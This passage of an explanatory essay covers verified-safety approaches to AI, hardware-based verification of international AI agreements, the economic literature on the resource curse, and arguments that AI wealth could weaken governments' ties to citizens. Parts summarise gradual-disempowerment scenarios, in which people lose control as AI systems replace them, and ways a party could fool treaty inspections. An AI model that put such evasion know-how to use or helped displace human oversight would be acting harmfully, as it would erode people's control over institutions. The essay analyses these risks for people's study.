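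This is a good answer for a power grid, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. To cover human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could include a range of things each person might do, and the verifier would check every one. But someone might misuse almost any advice, so a verifier that considered everything people might do would have to reject nearly all of it. If it considered only some of those actions, the guarantee would depend on a guess about what people will do.

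Another approach is to have AI write ordinary programs that a computer can verify, and then use those programs in place of the AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limits of this approach with a physicist who can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their own mother. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can compete with machine learning at tasks that people can do but can't write down a method for.

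ARIA, the British government's research agency, runs a programme based on these ideas. It dropped its search for a team to build specialised AI because ordinary models were improving so quickly that it expected them to have most of the necessary skills soon (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme now concentrates on tools for modelling and proof, and one possible demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. Nora Ammann expects in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. People would have to examine those closely. Some of them, such as how much risk is acceptable, are political choices that no proof can settle.

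### When easy checking invites careless work

Most checks will miss some faults, and how much this matters depends on what people submit. Suppose a check catches 90% of faulty submissions and never rejects a sound one. If a fraction *f* of submissions is faulty, the faulty share of those that pass is

0.1*f*/(0.1*f* + 1 − *f*).

| Faulty submissions per 1,000 | Faulty ones that pass | Sound ones that pass | Faulty share of what passes |
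|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| 600 | 60 | 400 | 13% |
| 800 | 80 | 200 | 29% |

If authors stop checking their own work because a machine will do it, the faulty share of submissions might rise from 20% to 60%. Even if the machine caught the same proportion of faults as before, the faulty share of the work reaching users would rise more than fivefold from 2.4%. To bring that share back to 2.4%, the machine would have to catch 98.3% of faults.

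Without any check, and with authors as careful as before, 20% of what users received would have been faulty. At 13%, users are still better off, but the authors' carelessness means they miss some of the improvement that checking could have brought. Users would end up worse off than without the check if more than about 71% of submissions were faulty.

A bad program is more likely to pass if its author can keep submitting new versions. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An AI can make ten attempts in minutes, so limiting or recording attempts would help. Carelessness does little harm when Lean checks a proof of a well-understood statement, because the kernel catches nearly every bad step. It does more harm in the specification, where a human reader is often the last check.

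### Making AI agreements enforceable

Cheap verification could also make promises between rivals easier to trust. Companies or countries may all prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down because none can be sure that the others will. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that safety guarantees anyone can audit would help such parties cooperate even where trust is low.

Suppose breaking an agreement would bring a country benefits worth 10, and the other parties would impose penalties worth 20 if they caught it. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2, so the country gains by cheating. Raising the chance to 95% raises the expected penalty to 19, which outweighs the benefits. Detection also has to be fast. Annual inspections would do little good if a few months' lead were enough to win.

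AI is easier to monitor than most software because training the largest models requires huge numbers of specialised chips, and the data centres that hold them use a lot of electricity. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and check its location from time to time. The chip could also keep a signed record of the computations it runs, which inspectors would compare with what the owner declared.

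Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of examining every one. If a country secretly diverts 1% of its registered chips to a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The sample needed is almost the same size whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million. But sampling from a register can't reveal chips that were never on it, so inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres, for example by their electricity use. A country that could forge the records would pass however many chips the inspectors sampled.

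Like a specification, a rule can be met without achieving its purpose. A treaty might limit computing power because inspectors can measure it, although the signatories fear dangerous capability. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power for the same capability, so every party could obey a fixed limit while the danger grew.

### Revealing only the fact to be checked

Neither companies nor armies will let a rival read their models and data. Cryptographers have a partial solution, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A simple version uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind inspector who doubts that they differ. The inspector hides the balls, may swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who sees colour can always answer correctly. A bluffer would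 have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The inspector can therefore become convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red.

A data centre could in principle use a more complicated version to prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, without disclosing the model or its data. Another option is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps a computation secret even from the machine's owner and confirms which program ran. Two governments could agree on an auditing program, run it in such hardware and see only its yes-or-no answer. They would have to trust the hardware, which is difficult if one of them made it.

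Ammann considers both techniques relevant but thinks they need more work before they suit systems of this size and kind. It's also hard to establish that a certificate belongs to the system in use and not to a harmless one that its owner keeps for inspections. Politics may be the larger obstacle. ARIA's programme originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safety checks. By May 2026 it considered timely international agreement less likely and had turned to making society more resilient instead.

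### Surveillance and bad rules

A chip that can report a forbidden training run could also report what a journalist asks an AI to translate. Governments would have a legitimate reason to install the monitoring, and a later government could repurpose it without replacing any hardware. AI would also let that government read the results without the large numbers of officials this used to require.

A zero-knowledge proof can reveal whether a data centre exceeded the limit while keeping everything else secret, but it could also reveal whether a person criticised the president. The protection therefore has to come from restricting what can be checked. Designers could build monitoring only into chips for large data centres, leaving it out of phones and laptops. They could also restrict the hardware to a fixed list of checks on total computing power, and require several governments to approve any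 addition. This would stop one government from abusing the system alone, but it wouldn't stop all of them from abusing it together.

Perfect enforcement can also preserve a bad rule. In Trammell's model, a limit that protects people while safety work is modest can leave them worse off than no limit once that work has advanced. When enforcement is loose, people sometimes get around an outdated rule, and others learn that nothing terrible happened. If the chips cannot exceed the limit, nobody can produce that evidence without permission, and any government that benefits from the old limit can block a change. A treaty could reduce this danger by allowing supervised trials above the limit and making the limit expire unless the parties renew it. But one country could then end a limit that was still needed by refusing to renew it.

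## What sudden resource wealth has done to states

No country has had an AI windfall yet, but many have struck oil, gas or diamonds. Some became rich and stayed well governed, while others ended up with heavy debts, entrenched dictators or civil wars. Since the 1990s, economists and political scientists have argued about the resource curse, the disputed finding that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse economically or politically. Much of the argument is about whether a country that found oil did better or worse than it would have without it, a comparison the three-world test also requires.

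### How oil can shrink a country's factories

One economic explanation is Dutch disease, a term *The Economist* coined in 1977 after a natural gas boom in the Netherlands hurt Dutch manufacturers.

When a country starts exporting oil, the exporters change their dollars into local currency, which raises the currency's value. A furniture factory that used to get 1,000 units of local currency for a chair sold abroad for $100 might now get 800. It can't raise the dollar price, because foreign factories would take its customers. Its workers can now earn more by building houses or serving meals for people with oil money, because builders and restaurants don't compete with imports and can raise their prices. Labour and investment therefore move out of manufacturing, even though the oil industry employs few people.

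In *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, Sachs and Warner (1997) point out that a decline in manufacturing does no harm in itself, because the country can buy manufactured goods with its oil money. The decline becomes a problem if manufacturing has benefits that other work lacks, for example because skills learned in one factory spread to others. They concede that the evidence for such benefits was "somewhat speculative".

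If a resource boom does slow growth, it can eventually leave a country poorer than it would have been without the boom. Suppose oil raises income by 20% at once but slows growth from 3% a year to 2%. The country is better off for about 19 years and worse off after that. A study covering the first ten years would find a gain, while one covering forty would find a net loss.

Sachs and Warner compared countries' exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of the economy, with their growth over the next 20 years. Countries where that share was 16 percentage points higher tended to grow about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly, though other versions of the calculation put the difference as low as 0.6 points. If the exports caused the slower growth, they would have left income between 12% and 26% lower after 20 years.

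The pattern remained when Sachs and Warner allowed for trade policy, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices, and when they left out the oil exporters. Manufacturing exports also grew more slowly in countries that relied on resources, which is consistent with Dutch disease. But these findings cover a particular period. In the nineteenth century, coal and iron ore helped Britain, Germany and the United States industrialise, because high shipping costs meant steelmakers needed supplies nearby.

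### Dependent on oil or just rich in it

Sachs and Warner's measure can mislead because it divides exports by the size of the economy. Suppose two countries each export $1,000 worth of oil per person. The first is peaceful and earns another $9,000 per person from everything else, so oil exports are 10% of its income. The second is at war and earns only another $1,000, so its share is 50%. The country at war looks five times as dependent on oil, even though its oil exports per person are worth the same. If the war also slows its growth, a statistical comparison may wrongly attribute the slow growth to oil.

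Researchers therefore distinguish dependence from abundance, which is the value of a country's resources per person. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, summarises work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that abundance was associated with faster growth and better institutions. They argue that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on resources.

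Sachs and Warner had a partial answer. They also found slower growth in countries with more land per person, a measure that a bad government can hardly change. But land per person is a very rough guide to how much oil or copper a country has.

Measures of resource abundance are biased in the opposite direction. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, explains that companies explore less in dictatorships and war zones, so more of the oil there stays undiscovered. Rich democracies have about 12 times as much recorded mineral wealth per person as poor countries. Studies of abundance can therefore make resources look more helpful than they are, while studies of dependence can make them look more harmful. These biases could help explain why the two kinds of study disagree about growth.

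Even with a perfect measure, researchers could choose the wrong comparison. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, criticise studies of health and education that compare countries with the same income per person. Oil raises income directly, so a poor country that strikes oil may soon have the income of one that spent a century industrialising. Its hospitals will look bad by comparison, even if they are better than they would have been without oil. A few studies avoid this problem by controlling only for conditions that existed before the oil, and find that resources improve human development on average.

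### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways this could keep a ruler in power. Some historians think that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings wanted to tax them. A ruler with oil can leave people untaxed, which gives them less reason to ask where the money goes. The ruler can also buy support with jobs and subsidies or hire more police.

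Not everyone accepts the argument about taxes. The political scientist John Waterbury found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

Ross examined data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. The pattern was similar for exports of other minerals.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, replied that this could be a statistical artefact. Countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways, such as culture or colonial history, that also affect democracy. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. If oil helps dictators stay in power, a country should become less democratic, or at least stop becoming more so, as its oil income grows. They found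 no such general tendency. They judged that only eight of 53 states that relied on resources might have suffered from a resource curse.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reran the analysis with the same data and found a curse that began around 1980. Most of the years since 1800 provide little evidence about oil's effects, because no country produced $100 worth per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the rents. Then oil prices soared and governments nationalised the industry, so the money went to rulers.

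The timing fits this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

Andersen and Ross also reject the way Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 states. Many of those states became more democratic, but states without oil became much more so over the same period. The oil states' gains are therefore weak evidence that oil didn't hinder democracy.

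This is a good reply, though it leaves only about 25 years of evidence. In those years democracy spread across Latin America and eastern Europe but much less in the Middle East, where many of the oil states are, so it is hard to separate the effect of oil from that of region. Russia, Angola and Malaysia also had plenty of oil and had made no transition to democracy by 2008, so the pattern isn't purely regional. Ross's 2015 review cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative and fairly robust effect on democracy. The evidence that oil helps dictatorships last is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slows growth.

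### A bigger prize for holding office

Rents also make political office more valuable to people who want to steal. Brazil offers an unusually good test of this, which Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Political Resource Curse*. They start with a model of a mayor whose voters see the services they receive but not the theft. If the mayor has a budget *τ* and steals *r*, the town receives services worth

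*g* = *θ*(*τ* − *r*),

where *θ* is the mayor's competence. With a budget of 100, a mayor who steals 10 provides 10% less than an honest one and looks 10% less competent. With a budget of 200, the same mayor can steal 20 and look no worse.

In the model, the extra money also attracts worse challengers. Able people have more to lose outside politics if auditors catch them stealing, so the chance to steal appeals more to less able people. The mayor can then steal more and still win against these weaker opponents.

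To test this, Brollo and colleagues used the population brackets that determine how much money Brazil's federal government gives each town. A town of 10,189 people should get a third more than a town of 10,188 in the same state, although little else is likely to differ between them. These payments provide about 40% of towns' revenue, while local taxes provide only 6% in the smaller towns that the study covers. Since 2003, the government has also chosen towns by lottery for audits, which the researchers used to compare corruption on either side of each threshold.

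In the 2012 version of the paper, a 10% increase in transfers raised the share of towns with serious corruption by 7.3 percentage points, about 16% of the average. The same increase lowered the share of challengers with a college degree by 2.7 percentage points and raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 percentage points. Voters also punished exposed corruption less in towns just above a threshold, as the model predicts.

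Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, re-examined these results using 1,157 observations from audited towns. The effect on corruption held up. A large (one standard deviation) increase in transfers more than doubled the share of audited money involved in serious violations. The effects on challengers' education and on re-election did not hold up, though this may be because Jiang used a smaller sample.

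Jiang also tried a different method and got the opposite result for corruption, which was lower in towns that received more than the formula entitled them to. This evidence is weaker because extra money isn't assigned almost by chance, as a town's side of a threshold is. Jiang suggests that the government may send more to towns it considers honest. So there is good evidence that windfalls increased corruption in these towns, but much less evidence that they drove away good candidates.

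A windfall can leave townspeople better off even if it increases corruption. If a town gets an extra 100 and the mayor steals 30, residents still have 70 more than before. Brollo and colleagues cite a study of the same kind of transfers in the 1980s, which found that they increased spending on schools and improved literacy. In such cases, theft reduces the residents' gain. Residents would be worse off overall if the windfall led to such bad government that the town also wasted much of its old budget.

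### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Averages hide enormous differences between countries. Eibl and Hertog compare how Oman and Equatorial Guinea fared under their long-serving rulers, Sultan Qaboos and Teodoro Obiang. Both countries were desperately poor when these men took power in the 1970s.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rents per person, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 a year | just over $8,000 a year |
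| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog describe Equatorial Guinea's figures as infant mortality, which leaves out children who die after their first birthday. If they are right, the true gap is even wider.

Oman's rulers weren't always generous with oil money. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, received the first of it in the 1960s and refused to share it. In 1968 he gave 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools caused rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

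The rebellion began anyway, in the south in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country. Their main complaint was that Omanis remained poor while the oil money came in. In 1970, as the revolt threatened to spread to the cities, Qaboos deposed his father with British support. He built schools and clinics at once, partly to win people away from the rebels. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. With oil money, Qaboos could pay for schools, clinics and a stronger army at the same time.

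Eibl and Hertog conclude from a study of countries around the world that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they fear a mass movement that could overthrow them. Fifteen years after such a movement appeared, oil-rich states had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher than similar states that had faced no such threat. The results for primary schools were mixed. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement where rebels wanted their own state, since better public services don't satisfy a demand for independence. They also found none in countries without oil, which often can't afford both soldiers and schools.

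The study matches countries by their earlier trends, but rebellions don't happen at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. In Oman, British advisers and a quarrel within the royal family also played a part. Another explanation, from Bellinger's *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?*, is that rulers who expect to lose power soon spend oil money on their supporters instead of on public health. This doesn't obviously fit Obiang, who has ruled for more than four decades, although a dictator can stay in power that long while constantly fearing a coup.

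Qaboos's generosity saved many children's lives, but it also helped him defeat the rebels and remain an absolute ruler. By the three-world test, Omanis were almost certainly better off for the oil, even though it gave them no say in how the government spent the revenue.

### Did Norway and Botswana build their institutions first?

In *Natural Resources*, Ploeg (2011) names Norway and Botswana as countries that did well with resource wealth while others did badly. A common explanation is that Norway and Botswana already had good institutions when the money arrived.

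This fits Norway well. It had a parliament from 1814 and universal suffrage from 1913, long before companies found its first big oil field in 1969. By then it also had a capable civil service and citizens who were used to paying income tax and voting governments out. With these institutions, Norway could create further safeguards, such as its later limit on how much oil money the government should spend. But Norway was also already prosperous, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from its institutions.

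Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, and prospectors found a major diamond deposit a year later. It has held competitive elections ever since and grew very fast for decades. Botswana is the most dependent country in the table of mineral exporters in Ross's 2001 paper, with mineral exports worth 35% of its economy. So even a country that was poor when it found minerals can come to depend on them without becoming a dictatorship.

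It is less clear that Botswana built its institutions first, because its national government was only a year old when the diamonds were found. Scholars often point to older traditions, especially the public assemblies in which Tswana chiefs had to listen to criticism. Botswana's early leaders also gave mineral rights to the state instead of the districts before anyone knew how valuable the diamonds would be, which may have prevented a fight between regions. Bostrom saw the same advantage in agreeing to share the benefits of AI before anyone knows who will build it.

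Two successes can't prove a rule, since anyone who starts with successful countries will find something good in their past. Matata Ponyo Mapon and Tsasa (2019), in *L'artefact de la malédiction des ressources naturelles*, look at mineral exporters more broadly. The countries that do badly all rely on a narrow range of exports, but some countries with an equally narrow range do well. Using World Bank ratings, they find that the countries that do badly have worse leadership and governance. They conclude that the resource curse is an artefact and that bad government is the real curse.

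Their examples refute the idea that resources ruin every country, but Ross's review notes that hardly any researcher believes this. The ratings are also hard to interpret because they come after decades of mining. A low rating could mean that a country was always badly governed, or that mining money corrupted its government. The audits in Brazil show that money can corrupt a government, at least in small towns.

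### Why the timing matters

Oil seems to help rulers keep the political system they already have. This is well supported for dictatorships, but the results for democracies are mixed. According to Ross's review, some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it strengthens rich democracies with strong institutions and weakens other democracies. This is a good reason to make a government accountable before a windfall, because afterwards its leaders have more money to resist accountability.

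In Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to harm democracy when governments took control of the income from it, in some countries decades after its discovery. A country that has already found oil may therefore still have time to decide how the government will collect the income and who will check what it spends. It would also matter who receives the money from AI, whose profits would go to companies first.

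Oman shows that a government can start making good use of its wealth after the money has begun to arrive. But this took a rebellion and a coup, and the new ruler offered public services instead of political rights. Other countries that wait for a crisis may also get services such as schools but no elections.

Elections are not enough either, because they restrain mayors most when the mayors want another term and face capable challengers. The Brazilian towns already had elections when the extra transfers came, and corruption still rose. It rose less where the mayor's challengers were better educated, and another study that Brollo and colleagues cite found less corruption in towns where the mayor could run again.

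## Whether AI wealth would weaken governments' ties to citizens

Oil allowed some governments to live without taxing their citizens' work. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that AI could do the same for governments everywhere, and they called the danger the intelligence curse. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI and robots will do almost any job better, more cheaply and more reliably than people, and competition will force employers to use them.
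2. Income will then go mainly to whoever owns the AI and the chips, land and energy it needs. Governments will live on taxes from these owners instead of taxes on workers.
3. Companies and governments will lose their economic reason to invest in people, for example through wages, schools and fair courts.
4. People whose work nobody needs will have little leverage to object. They can't strike, and surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolt hopeless.
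5. Unless something changes these incentives, most people will end up poor and powerless in a very rich economy.

Drago and Laine accept that parents might still prefer human teachers. But they argue that a government would gain nothing financially from paying for schooling, and parents without an income couldn't pay for it themselves.

They also say that the powerful have two reasons to care about ordinary people: ordinary people bring in money, and they can affect who stays in power. AI would directly remove the first reason, so the argument depends on whether people who no longer bring in money can still vote a government out.

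### A warning sign in the tax figures

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They compare corporate tax in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, with resource income elsewhere.

| Source of revenue | Share of government revenue |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax, OECD average (2022) | 11.5% |
| Oil, Norway | about 30% |
| Mining, Democratic Republic of the Congo | about 33% |
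| Oil, Saudi Arabia | 75% |

They would conclude that the curse was taking hold once rich countries' revenue resembled that of the resource states more than the OECD average. That is a long way off. If other revenue stayed the same, corporate tax in the average OECD country would have to grow to 3.3 times its present size to reach Norway's share, and to 23 times to reach Saudi Arabia's.

Norway also shows that a country can show the warning sign and remain a well-run democracy, so the sign measures exposure to the danger, not the harm itself. The sign could also mislead if wages fell. If taxes on wages provided half of a government's revenue and wages fell by half, corporate tax would rise from 11.5% of revenue to about 15% without companies paying any more. That government would be short of money, not rich enough to ignore its citizens.

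### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader process in which people could lose control even if no one tried to take it and every AI did what it was told. It distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working in their interests. One is explicit, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is implicit and comes from institutions' need for people. An economy needs workers and customers, and a government needs staff and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. This need is easy to overlook because no institution has ever been able to do without people.

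If AI can replace people in all these roles, companies and governments that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that don't. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws so complicated that citizens needed another AI to understand them. Kulveit and colleagues also include culture, which Drago and Laine mostly leave out. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers, which limited how much they could harm those followers, but an ideology that AI systems created and spread would not have that limit.

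The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Nobody would be poor, but people would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their work. Someone who fears losing the payment may think twice about protesting. The payments would therefore make people rely even more on the political system while AI may be weakening it.

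*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token (the small chunk of text companies use to measure it) and passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because acting early might secure the money but doesn't ensure that a later government will spend it on the public. The paper also overstates its case by saying that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Oman, as the country's low child mortality shows.

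Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment clearly lowers living standards, since people who are relatively disempowered could still be much better off materially than they would be without AI.

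### When the companies hold the money

Oil states usually control their oil, whereas AI belongs mostly to private companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers how this could leave governments in a weaker position than oil rulers. If AI displaces workers, income tax revenue falls just as more people need welfare. The government then has to negotiate with AI companies to replace the lost revenue, and the companies gain a say in government spending in return.

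Customers could be in a similar position. A firm that has dismissed its accountants and reorganised around one company's AI can't easily go back, so the AI company could raise its price and take most of the savings. Carvalho adds that a company could threaten to cut off a whole country, which would be like a national strike. Governments outside the United States would also find American AI companies hard to tax. A company can move its patents to a tax haven and charge its foreign branches for using them, which makes the branches' profits look small.

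Carvalho's most extreme scenario is that the rich stop selling things. A family that owns a car factory currently pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and its purchases. If it converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. This scenario seems much less likely than the other dangers. Carvalho notes that a single company in Taiwan makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, produces, so even a very rich family would have to keep buying chips. A government could also still tax the family's land.

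The last of Carvalho's mechanisms is a decline in human skill. In 2023 a new version of Google DeepMind's AlphaCode outperformed about 85% of participants in programming contests, up from about half for the previous version. A student who hears this may decide not to learn programming. The next group of graduates is then less skilled, employers use more AI, and later students have even less reason to learn. Carvalho presents this as part of a worst case and acknowledges good evidence that AI currently makes programmers and customer-support workers more productive. But if skills did decline, AI could replace workers sooner than it would through technical progress alone.

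### How far AI resembles oil

Companies can build AI models similar to their rivals', whereas an oil well has one owner. One reader of Drago and Laine's argument thought that nobody could live off AI as a rentier lives off oil, because rivals would soon overtake any company that stopped improving its models. Carvalho takes this possibility seriously, particularly since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost.

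Suppose an accountant earns $50,000 a year and an AI can do the same work with $10,000 worth of computing. A company with no rivals could charge almost $50,000 and collect nearly $40,000 in rent. Competition would push the price towards $10,000, and most of the savings would go to customers. But in both cases the accountant loses the job and the government loses the tax on the salary. Competition would therefore do much to stop a few companies from collecting all the rent, but it would only partly solve the intelligence curse.

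Making AI cheaper is a remedy with the same limitation. In *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, Ng wants to lower the price of AI tools and train as many people as possible to use them. This helps as long as a person with an AI can do something that the AI can't do alone. But Ng worries that AI may eventually leave many people unable to earn even the minimum wage. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that companies want to sell a good product to as many people as possible, as Tesla does with its cars, and Ng replied that Tesla sells few cars to people who earn nothing.

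AI's need for chips and electricity makes it more like oil. Even if anyone can copy a model, nobody can run it at scale without hardware that few companies make. The rents may therefore go to chipmakers and power companies instead of the companies that train models. Data centres are also hard to move, so governments can tax them more easily than software.

Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse could be worse than the resource curse because AI doesn't run out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries, and therefore its people's skills, because demand for oil may fall one day. A government funded by AI might never have such a reason. This is true of AI in general, but one company's advantage can disappear much faster than an oil field. Norway has produced oil since the 1970s, while a leading AI model can be outdated within a year. A country that relies on one successful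 AI company therefore has good reason to develop other sources of income. Drago and Laine's argument is stronger for a country that hosts many AI companies or controls the chips they all need.

The comparison between AI wealth and oil wealth is weakest where AI helps people do their jobs. AI might make a teacher more productive in a way that oil revenue doesn't. Average pay is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output, so pay can rise while the share falls. If the share drops from 60% to 50%, average pay still rises as long as output per worker grows by more than 20%.

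*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds, in an economic model, that when AI and workers complement each other, more AI raises wages even as a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. When AI is a perfect substitute for workers, output per worker still rises but wages fall. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that lowered that share could make workers better off. This assumes competitive markets, and workers would lose if their share fell because powerful companies were charging more.

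Rising wages wouldn't refute the intelligence curse, though. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow while AI still leaves some tasks to people, then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last of those tasks. Workers would have the most power to demand protection early on, while wages were still growing, but they would have little reason to worry then.

### Would voters let it happen?

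Many oil states were poor and undemocratic before they found oil, while AI wealth may come first to countries with long-established elections. One reader of Drago and Laine pointed out that it is easier to keep people poor than to take away their income, and easier not to build a school than to close one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that someone will have to receive the gains from automation, so governments can redistribute them to people who lose their jobs.

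Pensioners are an encouraging precedent. Most no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. The treatment of children, who can't vote, is less encouraging. In 2021 the United States expanded a tax credit for families, which lifted about 3.7 million children out of poverty. Congress let the expansion expire, and child poverty rose sharply the following year. So governments do sometimes help people who bring them neither money nor votes, but such help may not last.

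Helping people could also become cheaper. If AI made the economy ten times larger, giving everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of output. Even a few generous owners might be able to pay for a great deal of help. This assumes that necessities don't become much more expensive, which they could if people had to compete with AI for land and energy.

Drago and Laine accept that good democratic government can break the curse, as it did in Norway. Some of their readers are more pessimistic and think democracy depends on rulers needing the public as workers and soldiers. History is consistent with both views. Carvalho describes how advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the unrest that followed the industrial revolution. But the workers who won those reforms could stop production by striking, which workers replaced by AI could not do. Carvalho also cites research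 finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts all make matters worse, and none includes protests or political movements that could slow the process. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail. People are likely to resist long before AI has taken most jobs, while they can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Whether that is early enough depends on how quickly AI replaces them.

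### Workers' share of income

If the curse is beginning, the earliest sign should be a fall in workers' share of income, which is at a record low in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the official figure for businesses outside farming. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that the series goes back to 1947 and that the share was 63.9% in early 2000. An index of the share in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7% in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4%.

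A broader measure, the share of American income that goes to workers' pay and benefits, has also fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which that share was less than half.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in labor's share of US national income, because it happened before ChatGPT existed. Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech that the share began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) also says the share reached its record low before the AI boom had really begun.

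The past year's decline in workers' share of output could be partly due to AI, but other causes are hard to rule out. The official measure counts import taxes as part of output, so higher tariffs can lower workers' share even if profits don't rise. Haver Analytics, which excludes these taxes, found that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but in data up to early 2026 it saw no sign yet of the further drop that many people expect from AI. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is consistent with income moving to owners, but it doesn't show how much of the shift was due to AI.

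American federal revenue from corporate income tax fell by about 15% in fiscal year 2025, to roughly 9% of the total, partly because a new law let companies deduct their investments sooner. These figures don't show the shift that Drago and Laine expect either. If the fall continued while wages lost ground, the American government would be closer to Carvalho's scenario, in which it struggles to collect revenue, than to a rentier state.

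These figures concern only the first two premises of the intelligence curse. Evidence for the other two would be governments spending less on schools and health because they no longer needed skilled workers, or ignoring voters without losing office. Workers' share of income has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000, but nobody has shown that this fall caused governments to do either.

### Taiwan and South Korea

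Taiwan and South Korea already earn a great deal from AI hardware. Kulveit and colleagues mention both as autocracies that became democracies partly because they needed educated citizens to develop their economies. If this need helped create the two democracies, a large income from a few chip companies might in time weaken them.

Taiwan's chip wealth has so far had a different effect, with politicians competing for votes sharing a windfall that the government could have kept. After tax revenue far exceeded the budget, the opposition majority in the legislature pushed through a payment of NT$10,000 (a little over US$300) to almost everyone in 2025, though the government objected at first. Chips were only one source of the extra revenue, and a single payment matters much less than lasting influence over the budget.

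South Korea shows a more familiar problem with relying on one industry. Its corporate tax revenue fell from about 104 trillion won in 2022 to about 63 trillion in 2024, largely because memory-chip prices collapsed. Oil states face a similar problem when oil prices fall, and this risk gives the government a reason to keep other taxpayers prosperous.

Neither country's experience has yet tested the central claim of the intelligence curse, because chipmakers still need skilled people. In 2025 the South Korean company SK Hynix agreed with its union to set aside a tenth of its operating profit for staff bonuses. Its workers could demand this because the company couldn't make chips without them.

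## How a windfall clause would share AI profits

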